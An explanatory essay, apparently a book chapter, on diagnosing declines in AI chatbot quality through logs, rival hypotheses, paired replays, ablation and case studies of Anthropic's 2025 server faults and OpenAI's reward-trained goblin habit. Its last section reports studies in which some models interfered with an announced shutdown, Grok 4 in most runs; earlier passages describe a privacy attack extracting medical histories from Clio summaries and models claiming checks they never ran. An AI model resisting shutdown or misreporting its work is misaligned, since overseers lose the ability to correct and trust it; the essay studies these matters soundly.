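According to the system's analysis of one set of difficult academic questions, 94 of 112 wrong answers involving Python came from code that ran without errors but calculated the wrong thing. This adds little to the fact that the answers were wrong. A more useful finding was that the agent cross-checked its work in 19 runs and never caught the mistake, because the checks used the same wrong method. A developer who read this would know not to expect much from simply adding more cross-checks.

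To test whether the reports help people, the researchers gave them to professional engineers, who had a fixed time to improve an agent's harness. A comparison group got reports from Claude Code, which also divided the work between scouts and investigators but lacked the shared table of data. The engineers didn't know which system had written their report.

| Task | Engineers per group | Original harness | With Claude Code's report | With Insights Generator's report |
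|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets, tasks passed | 6 | 27.0% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| Long professional tasks, tasks passed | 8 | 19.4% | 18.4% | 20.5% |

The spreadsheet result is impressive, and a difference that large between the two groups would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.016). On the longer tasks, both groups ended up within about a percentage point of where they started. Everyone in a group read the same report, so the study compares one report with another and can't show how much the quality of either system's reports varies.

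Twelve experts rated individual findings without knowing their source. The systems nearly tied, at 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5, and the experts agreed poorly with each other. An analysis cost about $44 for the shorter runs and $174 for the longer ones. None of the systems' reports produced a clear improvement in automated tests on the long tasks with spending capped at $10 to $50.

All of these tests used benchmark runs with known outcomes, so the investigators could compare successes with failures. The shop would first need a measure of failure it trusted, such as whether a customer phoned about the same order within a week. It could then use a tool like this to look for possible problems, as long as someone read the quoted transcripts before acting on a finding.

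### How far to trust recorded reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the log may contain it. Reading it can save a lot of time by suggesting what to test. If the reasoning includes "the instructions ask for brevity, so leave out the order number", the team has good reason to test the instruction about brevity.

A model's written reasoning may be an incomplete or inaccurate account of what happened inside the model. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of how faithfully written reasoning reflects the process behind an answer, cites research suggesting that a model's internal state can contain information missing from its reasoning. For example, an instruction to be brief may have shortened a reply even if the reasoning never mentions brevity.

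The team should check the model's written reasoning against the rest of the log wherever it can. If the reasoning includes "I have checked the order" and the log has no lookup call, the check didn't happen. The log has no such record for claims about motive, so the only good test is to change the suspected influence and see whether the replies change. An explanation the chatbot gives afterwards is even weaker evidence than the logged reasoning, because it is new text that may have little to do with how the model arrived at the original reply.

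The logs may also contain little reasoning. Some products hide the model's reasoning or show only a summary of it, and in the Claude Code sessions that Boris Cherny examined, the model had not reasoned at all on the turns where it made things up.

### Reading logs without exposing people

Customers type addresses, illnesses and family disputes into chat windows, usually without expecting an employee to read them. Limits on access protect that privacy but hinder investigators. Anthropic has acknowledged that its privacy controls slowed its 2025 inquiry into degraded responses. The shop can reduce the conflict between privacy and investigation by starting with chats from customers who complained and agreed to a review, and by running scanners that return only counts. If the scanner uses another company's model, the shop also has to check that it may send the chats to that company.

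Large providers have built tools that summarise conversations so that staff don't need to read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's version. One model extracts facts such as the topic and language from each conversation, with instructions to omit private details. The system groups similar conversations and discards groups with too few conversations or users. Another model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and a final check removes any summary that still contains private information.

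In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. An example run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. The researchers audited 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final summaries, but they say Clio offers no formal guarantee of privacy.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed that Clio's privacy protections can fail. They tested a copy of Clio on artificial medical chats and assumed an attacker who could add conversations to the data and read the summaries. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, the attacker could extract the medical history from up to 65% of the targeted chats. The share fell when the system analysed many more conversations at once.

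Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. In August 2026 it announced a pilot that let outside researchers use the tool, now named Anthropic Insights, and reported that independent auditors could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't cover attacks by those researchers or their acquaintances. They think the protection now depends mainly on how hard it is to insert enough conversations into Claude's traffic.

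Even when the privacy protections work, they limit what an investigator can find. If a tool discards groups of fewer than 50 chats, a fault that affected 20 customers will probably never appear in a summary. A summary such as "customers ask where their parcel is" looks the same whether or not the replies included the order. These tools can show the shop what its customers ask about and which topics are growing, but someone with permission still has to read the chat to find out why a reply was vague.

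## Turning a vague concern into a hypothesis that can fail

When the team reads the shop's chats, it will think of several reasons for the vague replies, and most will sound plausible at first. To choose between them, the team has to state each one precisely enough that an observation could prove it wrong.

Platt's *Strong Inference* (1964) repeats a possibly untrue story about a chemistry professor who explained to his class why one bond was longer than another. A student pointed out that, according to the table, it was shorter. The professor replied that this was still easy to understand, and gave a different reason. "The model gets confused" is the same kind of explanation, because it fits long, short and wrong replies equally well.

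### The parts of a usable hypothesis

A usable hypothesis has six parts. For the line about brevity in the shop's system prompt, they might be:

- Behaviour: replies to delivery questions leave out the order, even though the lookup returned it.
- Slice: all logged-in customers with an open order, whichever courier has the parcel.
- Start: 5 March.
- Comparison: the same kind of chat in February, when 90% of replies cited the order.
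- Mechanism: the model follows the instruction to be brief by dropping details.
- Refutation: the share had already fallen before 5 March, or it stays low when the team removes the line.

If the hypothesis doesn't name a slice, a team that finds normal replies in one slice can always claim the fault is in another. If it doesn't name a start date, almost any recent change could be the cause. The mechanism leads to further predictions. For example, if the model drops details to be brief, its answers about returns should also have become shorter on 5 March.

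The team should write down what result would refute the hypothesis, including a numerical threshold, before anyone looks at the data. Otherwise someone may later count a fall as small as 90% to 88% as confirmation.

### Four explanations for the same drop

Refused lookups only partly explained why staff felt the chatbot was "worse lately". Even when the lookup worked, the share of replies to delivery questions that cited the order fell from 90% to about 80%.

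The table gives four explanations for those ten points, each in a different layer of the system. Each prediction assumes that its explanation is the only cause and that the new courier's customers send 20% of the questions.

| Hypothesis | Layer | Predicted share of replies that cite the order | Cheapest observation that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model version of 2 March leaves out details | Model weights | 80% from 2 March, for every courier | The share on 2–4 March, before anyone edited the prompt |
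| The line about brevity makes the model drop details | System prompt | 90% until 4 March, then 80% for every courier | The share on 5–8 March, compared with 2–4 March |
| Orders with the new courier have no status to report | Incoming data | From 9 March, 40% for the new courier and 90% for the others | The share for each courier since 9 March |
| More customers ask general questions that need no order | Users | Still 90% among customers who ask about their own parcel | The kinds of question in 200 chats from February and 200 from this week |

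All four observations come from logs the shop already has. The team should sort the questions first, because a change in what customers ask could happen on any date and be mistaken for one of the other causes. The team can then limit the remaining counts to customers who asked about their own parcel.

The sample-size formula used earlier gives about 200 chats per group to distinguish 80% from 90%, but only about 15 per group to distinguish 40% from 90%. The team can therefore check the courier explanation in under an hour.

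More than one explanation may be right, as Anthropic found with Claude Code. Suppose the share was 90% until 4 March, 85% on 5–8 March, and since then 85% for the old couriers and 60% for the new one. None of the four explanations fits these figures by itself. The line about brevity could account for a five-point drop for all customers. The missing status could account for a further 25-point drop for the fifth of customers served by the new courier, which lowers the overall share by another five points.

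A refutation also depends on other assumptions being correct. If the share was still 90% on 2–4 March, the team would normally drop the explanation about the new model. But those dates wouldn't test that explanation if the provider took a week to move the shop's requests to the new version.

### Looking where the explanations disagree

Platt, a biophysicist, wanted to know why some sciences advanced much faster than others. He credited a routine he called strong inference. A scientist lists alternative hypotheses, devises an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, runs it, and repeats the process with the hypotheses that remain. Platt recommended asking of any theory what experiment could disprove it, and of any experiment what hypothesis it could disprove.

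One of his examples is benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms. Chemists wanted to know whether the bonds around the ring alternate between two kinds or are all equivalent. Replacing two of benzene's hydrogen atoms should give five different compounds if the bonds alternate and three if they are equivalent. Chemists found three, and they didn't need precise measurements because they only had to count the compounds.

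Platt took his reason for keeping several hypotheses from the geologist T. C. Chamberlin, who observed that people with a single explanation grow fond of it and start bending the facts to fit it. At the shop, the manager who added the line about brevity may well prefer to blame the model rather than that line.

Platt's evidence is mostly success stories from molecular biology and particle physics. He doesn't check whether slower sciences used the same routine, so his essay can't show how much the routine sped up those two fields. The advice to test where hypotheses disagree has firmer support, because its benefit can be calculated.

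An observation favours one hypothesis over another by the ratio of the probabilities that each gives it. Suppose the team wants to separate the courier explanation from the one about brevity. It reads 20 chats with customers of the old couriers, and 19 of the replies cite the order. The courier explanation predicts 90% for these customers and the brevity explanation predicts 80%, so the ratio is

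(0.9 / 0.8)¹⁹ × (0.1 / 0.2) ≈ 4.7

in favour of the courier. Now suppose the team reads 20 chats with the new courier's customers instead, and 8 of the replies cite the order. The predictions are 40% and 80%, and the ratio is

(0.4 / 0.8)⁸ × (0.6 / 0.2)¹² ≈ 2,076.

Both sets of chats take equally long to read, but the second is far more informative. Another week of complaints about vague replies would have a ratio close to 1, because both explanations predict them.

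Richards Heuer, who worked for the CIA, built a similar idea into a procedure for intelligence analysts. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he gives the example of a high temperature, which is a sign that a patient is ill but is little help to a doctor in deciding which illness. In his procedure, the analyst draws a table with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, and marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. The analyst then deletes evidence that fits every hypothesis and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

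Heuer also distinguishes unproven hypotheses from disproved ones. If a team drops an explanation only because nothing supports it yet, nobody will look for evidence that might support it.

### Does Heuer's method improve judgement?

According to the Federation of American Scientists (2006), Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, found in a January 2000 paper that the method had a significant advantage over less formal approaches. Later experiments have been much less encouraging.

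In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation to work with or without the method. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man most probably belonged to, using 12 items of evidence and each tribe's share of the population. With the method, 36% chose the right tribe, compared with 33% without it.

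The method did lead more analysts to pay attention to which evidence was diagnostic (80% of those who used it, against 32% of the others). But only 12% of those who used it took the tribes' sizes into account, compared with 52% of the untrained group. The sizes mattered because the largest tribe was nine times as large as the smallest. Heuer's procedure has no step for including such starting probabilities. A team at the shop could make the same mistake if it ignored, for example, that most of its past faults had come from prompt edits.

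In Karvetski and Mandel's *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020), 227 people judged whether graffiti was the work of gang members or street artists. Using analysis of competing hypotheses didn't make their probabilities any more consistent with one another. The paper also cites an experiment in which people using the method treated two perfectly correlated clues as independent. The shop's team would make the same mistake if it counted a customer's complaint and the same customer's thumbs-down as two pieces of evidence. *Critical Epistemology for Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (2018) makes the related objection that the method can support conflicting rankings of the hypotheses from the same evidence.

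Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to play an expert witness in an abuse case. Those playing a witness hired by the defence relied more on evidence that helped the defence than those playing one hired for the alleged victim. Using the analysis of competing hypotheses, Heuer's structured procedure, made no significant difference to this. Participants who didn't use the procedure were also told to consider alternative hypotheses, so the study tested the procedure itself and doesn't show that considering alternatives is useless.

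The layout of the table may matter too. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 161 university staff and students evaluated hypotheses from information in different formats. People who saw the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence. Heuer's layout, with evidence in rows and hypotheses in columns, did not have this benefit. This is one study, mostly of young students, but putting the hypotheses in rows takes no extra work.

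The most relevant result for the shop comes from *What happened and what proves you wrong?* (Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 293 current and future German police officers a real case in which a court had convicted an innocent man. Some officers had to list how new evidence contradicted their first answer, and others had to list how it supported that answer. The instruction didn't change how guilty they thought the man was, but officers who had looked for contradictions proposed more next steps that could prove a theory wrong.

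Most of these experiments gave people a fixed file of evidence to judge. The shop's team can collect more, so choosing a good next test matters more than scoring the evidence it already has. Listing rival explanations and noting where they differ is worth the effort, but a tally of marks in a table is a poor reason to accept any of them.

### Where OpenAI's goblins came from

After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. In response, OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in the model's metaphors asked colleagues to include those words in the search. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. These percentages don't show how common the words were, since a rise from 4 to 11 mentions per 100,000 replies would also be 175%.

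The words became much more frequent with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI considered whether the model was simply reflecting a broad internet trend. In that case the mentions should have been spread fairly evenly across ChatGPT. In fact, they were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional personality with a playful style. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Its mention rate, compared with the rate elsewhere, was therefore

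(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78 times as high.

This rules out an even spread, but not a subtler version of the trend explanation. The model could have picked up the trend from the internet and followed it mainly when instructed to be playful, and the Nerdy system prompt asked for "playful use of language". People who choose Nerdy may also ask more questions about fantasy games, where goblins come up naturally. A stronger test would send the same ordinary questions to the same model with and without the Nerdy prompt, which would remove any difference between the users.

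OpenAI then suspected its personality training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers containing either word.

If creatures had no effect on the reward, about half of the datasets should have shown higher scores. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that produces 76.2% is 21, with higher scores in 16. If the datasets are independent, chance would produce 16 or more out of 21 only about 1.3% of the time, so it is an unlikely explanation.

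But the audit compared existing answers, and those that mentioned goblins may have been more playful in other ways too, so the reward could have been for their general style. To separate the effect of the word from that of the style, OpenAI could replace "goblin" with a plain word in otherwise identical answers and score both versions.

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the model also mentioned the creatures without it. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. It concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

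OpenAI varied the prompt in this comparison but not the reward, so the reward's role in the spread is an inference. Something else in the same training could have raised both rates. A stronger test would train two copies of a model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and compare their answers without the Nerdy prompt. That is expensive for a large model, but a short run on a smaller one could show whether such a habit spreads at all.

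OpenAI also infers a feedback loop. Answers that mentioned creatures scored well, some of the model's answers became examples for later training, and the model learned the habit again from those examples. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. This is evidence that the loop could operate, but it doesn't show how much it contributed.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. The withdrawal was the closest thing to an experiment on live traffic, although it had no comparison group. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins mentioned at the same rate as other users, total mentions should have fallen by about 66%. A much smaller fall would have suggested that these users' questions were prompting the mentions.

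GPT-5.5 was never deployed with the Nerdy personality, but its mentions of goblins rose again, so the Nerdy prompt can't be the whole explanation. The rise fits the training explanation, because GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI traced the habit. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Doing both was sensible, but if later models stop mentioning goblins, nobody will know which change had more effect.

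### When a count replaces the complaint

Users had complained about overfamiliarity, and OpenAI's account never returns to that complaint. An overfamiliar tone is harder to measure than mentions of goblins, and a model can call a stranger "my friend" and joke about their divorce without mentioning goblins at all. OpenAI may have dealt with the tone separately, but a drop in goblin mentions wouldn't be evidence that it had.

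The goblin count is narrow even as a measure of verbal tics. OpenAI later found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. If a model switched from goblins to trolls, the count would fall even though the habit remained. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.5 in Codex a standing instruction to avoid goblins, so a low count there is weak evidence that the underlying training has improved.

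The claim that a counted feature caused a complaint is also a hypothesis that can fail. OpenAI could test it by taking 200 answers with creature metaphors, making a copy of each without the creature, and asking people who see only one version to rate how overfamiliar it sounds. If the ratings are the same, the creature metaphors didn't make ChatGPT sound overfamiliar. Outside investigators, such as the users who analysed Claude Code, rely even more on substitute measures.

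The shop's measure has the same weakness. If the team adds an instruction to always mention the order, a customer may get a reply such as "Thank you for asking about order 48213. Deliveries usually take three to five working days." The share of replies that cite the order would rise to 100%, but the customer still wouldn't know where the parcel was. Someone should therefore read 50 replies a week, without knowing which version of the chatbot wrote them, and mark whether each one answers the customer's question.

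## Testing one explanation against another

The shop's logs contain only the combinations of conditions that happened to occur. To separate explanations that fit those logs equally well, the team has to change a condition on purpose and see whether the replies change.

### Making the fault happen again

An employee who asks the chatbot about a parcel and gets a vague reply has reproduced the symptom, which gives the team a case to try repairs on. This doesn't prove that the customer on 10 March had the same fault, because a refused lookup and a missing courier status can both produce that reply. The team should check that the test session resembles the customer's in other ways, such as whether the log contains a successful lookup.

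Failing to reproduce a fault is weaker evidence than it seems. If a fault affects 5% of attempts, a tester needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. No number of attempts is enough if the test setup lacks the condition that triggers the fault, as with the Claude Code bug in idle sessions.

### Replaying the same requests on two versions

In a replay, the team runs recorded requests through an old version of the chatbot and a new one. Both versions get the same questions from the same customers, so a change in the questions or customers can't explain a difference in the replies. The team also has to supply the lookup results from the original chat, because new lookups would include parcels that have arrived since then. Replay works best on the first reply in a conversation, because the customer's second message responded to that reply and may make no sense after a different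 one.

The test can mislead if the team uses only requests that one version answered poorly. Suppose the chatbot gives a poor reply to one question in five, purely at random. The team collects 100 poor replies from March and runs those questions through February's version, which answers about 80 of them well. March's version would also answer about 80 well on a second try, so the result doesn't show that February's version was better. For a fair comparison, the team has to generate new replies from both versions.

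Now suppose an AI company replays 1,000 coding tasks on both versions of a model, with these results:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 640 | 60 |
| Old version fails | 30 | 270 |

The pass rate has gone from 70% to 67%. The 910 tasks with the same result on both versions carry no information about which version is better. If the versions were equally good, the other 90 should split about evenly, like 90 coin tosses. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, measures how uneven the split is:

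(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10.

Equally good versions would produce a value this large only about 0.2% of the time (p ≈ 0.002), so the decline is probably real.

If the company had treated the results as two separate samples, the standard error of the difference would have been about 2.1 percentage points. The three-point drop would have been only 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Pairing the results by task reduces the standard error to √90 / 1,000, or 0.95 points, so the same drop is 3.2 standard errors. Tasks vary a lot in difficulty, and one of two separate samples can get more hard tasks by luck. Pairing removes that source of error because it compares each task with itself.

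It also makes the test cheaper. For an 80% chance of detecting this drop, the company needs about

7.84 × 0.09 / 0.03² ≈ 780

tasks, where 0.09 is the share of tasks on which the versions disagree. By the sample-size formula used earlier, separate samples would need about 3,800 tasks for each version.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of test for checking whether a cheaper way of running a model has harmed it. In one of the paper's experiments, a drop of 0.79 percentage points across several benchmarks was clearly significant when the results were paired (p ≈ 0.00002). The paper also recommends leaving out tasks whose results are unlikely to change, which nearly halved one benchmark while keeping most of the useful tasks. The shop could similarly leave out questions about opening hours.

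Some of the 90 disagreements would have occurred without any change of version. Even at temperature zero, where a model should always choose the most likely token, the same model can answer differently on different hardware or when its request is processed alongside different ones. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change the result, sometimes enough to change which token the model chooses. A good control is to run the old version twice on the same tasks and compare the results. If the two runs also produce 60 or 70 disagreements, split evenly between tasks only the first run passed and tasks only the second passed, then most of the 60 tasks that only the old version passed are not broken. The company would have to run those 60 several more times on both versions to find the ones that are.

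### Changing one part at a time

A replay of two releases can show that the new one is worse, but not which part is responsible. Ablation can identify the part by removing one at a time, as Anthropic did to find the length limit in Claude Code's system prompt. But it can miss a fault when either of two causes is enough to produce it. If the system prompt and a tool's description both contain instructions to keep answers short, the answers may stay short when only one of those instructions is removed.

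Swapping replaces one layer with its earlier version and leaves the rest alone. At the shop, this can supply a combination that the logs lack. The line about brevity was already in the prompt when the new courier's orders began arriving without a status, so no customer has had a missing status without that line. The team can replay the new courier's questions in all four combinations. The results might be these shares of replies that cite the order:

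| | Courier status present | Courier status missing |
|---|---|---|
| Without the brevity line | 90% | 86% |
| With the brevity line | 85% | 60% |

The brevity line alone lowers the score by five points and the missing status alone lowers it by four, but together they lower it by thirty. Perhaps when the status is missing, the chatbot normally gives the order number and explains that the courier has sent no update, and the brevity line makes it drop the explanation. Removing the line would recover 26 points, and restoring the status would recover 25. A team that tried only one of these repairs would attribute nearly the whole problem to the layer it changed.

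*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with the wording of prompts. In its system, CHIVE, one model looks for odd behaviour in another model's answers, then edits the prompt to find out what causes it. It typically tries 5 to 15 edits, and a full investigation costs $1–2.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 had to explain code containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 answers, it gave the wrong range for the numbers the function returns. When the investigating model renamed the two inputs `a` and `b` without changing the arithmetic, the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers. Neutral names didn't trigger the error, but other names that suggest a range, such as `upper` and `lower`, did, so the explanation can't be limited to the words "max" and "min".

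If an edit changes several things at once, investigators can't tell which of them mattered. Some behaviour also shifts after almost any edit. For example, the heroine of a story may change from Sarah to Anna. The shop's team should therefore reword an unrelated line of the prompt and see how much the replies change. If they change as much as they did when the brevity line was removed, the first result is little evidence that the brevity line mattered.

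Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether three tools that read a model's internal activity helped another model predict which edits would matter. None improved on predictions made from the transcript alone. For a team that can run the system, trying an edit makes more sense than predicting its effect.

### Tests on live traffic

Replays leave out the effects of real load and real customers. To capture these, the team can compare traffic that received a change with traffic from the same days that didn't. Suppose that in March, 58% of replies to delivery questions in busy hours cite the order, compared with 82% in quiet hours. Lookups fail mainly in busy hours, so the failed lookups seem to cause the 24-point gap.

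But people who write at lunchtime may ask different things from people who write at night. In February, when lookups almost never failed, the figures were already 87% and 93%. Subtracting that 6-point gap from the current one leaves 18 points. This calculation, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The figure for quiet hours fell too, by 11 points, which fits the earlier finding that the lookups aren't the only problem.

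A randomised live comparison, or A/B test, removes such differences between groups, except those that arise by chance. It can still mislead if the groups affect each other. If the chatbot makes more lookups without the brevity line, it will use up more of the shared quota and worsen the replies to customers who still have the line. The test would then overstate the benefit of removing it. The team should also randomise by customer rather than by message, or one conversation will mix both versions.

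A rollback tests a whole release at once. If the symptom stops when the team restores the old version and returns when the team reinstalls the new one, the release is very likely involved. A single rollback is weaker evidence because something else may have changed that day. Rolling back for a random half of customers avoids this problem because the other half shows what would have happened without the rollback.

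Rollbacks can mislead in two other ways. A symptom may persist after a rollback because the new version left something behind, such as bad notes in the chatbot's memory. A symptom may also stop while the fault remains, because something in the old version hides it. Anthropic had a fault of the second kind in 2025.

### Three faults at Anthropic in August and September 2025

In early August 2025, users began reporting worse answers from Claude. The reports became more frequent, and in late August Anthropic opened an investigation. It eventually found three unrelated faults in how its servers ran the models.

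| Fault | Models | Dates on Anthropic's own service | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix began on 4 September and reached all servers by 16 September | Worse answers, often for a whole conversation |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and 4.1; Sonnet 4 | 25–28 August; 25 August–2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code |
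| Compiler fault | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3 and perhaps some Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August; rollbacks on 4 September (Haiku 3.5) and 12 September (Opus 3) | Odd word choices on some requests |

The first fault sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests sent more of them to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.

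About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A small share of misrouted requests can affect that many people. If each message independently has a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sends 45 messages has a 30% chance of at least one going to the wrong server. But the routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. Some users therefore had long runs of bad answers while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other.

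Customers who reached the models through Amazon's or Google's cloud were much less affected. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and the other two faults didn't occur on either service. If the models' weights had got worse, these customers should have seen the same decline. Anyone with access to more than one supplier can compare the same model across them with little effort.

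Anthropic traced the corrupted output to a faulty server setting, which sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. The company rolled back the setting on 2 September. Foreign characters are easy to search for, and Anthropic now checks for unexpected characters before each deployment.

### How a workaround hid the compiler fault

The compiler fault was much harder to diagnose. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, in this case Google's TPUs. The fault lay in code that picks out the likeliest next tokens, and it reached users through a chain of reasonable decisions:

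1. Anthropic's models compute token probabilities as 16-bit numbers. To save time, the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits, which keep more digits. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4105 and 0.4110. In 16 bits both round to about 0.4102 and tie, but in 32 bits the second is larger. Two steps that should agree on the likeliest token could therefore disagree, and the token could drop out of consideration.
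2. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the likeliest token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero. It added a workaround for that case.
3. In August 2025, engineers traced the disappearance to the mismatch in precision. They rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which they believed was no longer necessary.
4. The workaround had also been hiding a different fault. To find the likeliest tokens quickly, the software used an approximate method called approximate top-k, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely candidates. For some batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could lose the likeliest token.
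5. With the workaround gone, those wrong results reached users.

Rolling back to the old code restored the workaround, so it could stop the symptom while leaving the faulty method in place. It would also have suggested that the August rewrite caused the fault, when the rewrite had only exposed an older one. Testing the code on different hardware was more informative. Anthropic's engineers wrote a short program that triggered the fault and found that the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors (CPUs), which showed that the fault lay in how the code ran on TPUs.

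The same prompt could work once and fail the next time because the fault depended on conditions unrelated to the prompt, such as which operations ran before and after the fault, whether debugging tools were on, and the batch size, which is the number of requests a server processes together. An engineer who reran a customer's prompt alone on a quiet test server would probably have had a different batch size, and turning on debugging tools could make the fault disappear.

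### Why the evaluations missed the decline

Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. These evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. In a coding task, for instance, a model may write a wrong word, see the error message and correct it. The task then counts as passed, even though the user saw the mistake.

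The small share of affected requests made detection harder still. Suppose Sonnet 4 solved 70% of tasks on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall rate would fall by 0.08 percentage points, and a before-and-after comparison would need about five million attempts in each period to detect the drop. Comparing the two kinds of server directly would need at least about 360 attempts on each. The requests compared would also have to be of similar length, since the million-token servers were meant for long ones.

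An investigator would make that comparison only after suspecting the routing. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which looked like routine maintenance. The company has since built evaluations that better distinguish working servers from broken ones, and said it would run evaluations continuously on its live systems.

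### The rollback on Sonnet 4

Anthropic confirmed the compiler fault on Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the new code for that model on 4 September. On 9 September, Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two faults as resolved: the misrouting, and one affecting Haiku 3.5 and some Sonnet 4 requests. Three days later, it added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second fault. User reports about Opus 3 had matched the compiler fault, and Anthropic rolled back the code for that model too.

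On Sonnet 4, extensive investigation failed to reproduce the fault, but Anthropic rolled back the code anyway as a precaution. This was sensible, because a fault that depends on batch size and debugging tools can easily escape a test. Suppose the engineers thought it equally likely that Sonnet 4 had the fault or didn't, and that their tests would have found it 60% of the time if it was there. After the tests found nothing, the chance that the fault was there would still be

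0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%.

Anthropic later replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

The Sonnet 4 rollback couldn't show whether the model had ever had the fault, because Anthropic was fixing two other problems with the model at about the same time. The corrupted output ended on 2 September, and Anthropic began to fix the misrouting on 4 September. If answers improved that week, any of the three repairs could have been responsible. To find out, Anthropic would have had to treat some customers poorly by keeping the suspect code running for them.

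Anthropic also denied that it ever reduces quality because of demand or server load. Such deliberate throttling would be a rival explanation, since it could also make answers worse at busy times. The published dates and shares fit the three faults well, but outsiders would need hourly quality figures to check for throttling, and Anthropic hasn't released them.

### Inferring an agent's motive

When an AI agent does something alarming, investigators often have to work out whether it was confused or pursuing a purpose. It may have been confused because its instructions conflicted or left something out, and it resolved the gap badly. Or it may have been pursuing an aim that persists when the instructions are clear. "Purpose" here means a pattern in behaviour and implies nothing about feelings. To test the two explanations, an investigator can rerun the situation with the ambiguity removed and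 see whether the behaviour stops.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested one explanation against another in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025). The research group Palisade had reported that some models, partway through a series of maths problems, interfered with an announced shutdown. Some people took this as a sign of a survival drive. The DeepMind team built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and varied the conditions, running each version 1,000 times. They counted a run as compliant if the model immediately took the step that would shut it down.

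| Version of the test | Prediction if the model is confused about priorities | Prediction if it has a strong drive to stay on | Observed compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown interrupts the task, no advance warning | Low or mixed | Low | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | Higher, with some confusion left | Low | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly outranks the task | High | Low | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | High | Lowest | 100% |
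| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | High | Low | 100% |

The 7% makes the original behaviour look worse than it was, because the strict definition also counted an attempt to hand in answers early as non-compliance. The clear instruction in the third and fourth rows might have overridden a wish to stay on. The last row is especially useful because that version kept the original instructions and removed only the conflict with the task. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs each.

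Gemini's written reasoning supports the same explanation. When it didn't comply after the advance instruction, it wrote that it had to finish its task or save its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

The third version both settled the priority and told Gemini to keep requesting the next problem, because the model had sometimes stopped acting altogether, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. Some of the improvement may have come from this second instruction. The study also acknowledges that the test could miss a mild preference for staying on.

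Palisade got more mixed results when it clarified its own instructions. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that resistance to shutdown mostly fell but didn't disappear, and that in Grok 4 it rose from 93% to 97%. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording and found it less effective than its own. Ambiguous instructions therefore explain much of what Gemini, o3 and o4-mini did, but they may not explain Grok 4's behaviour.

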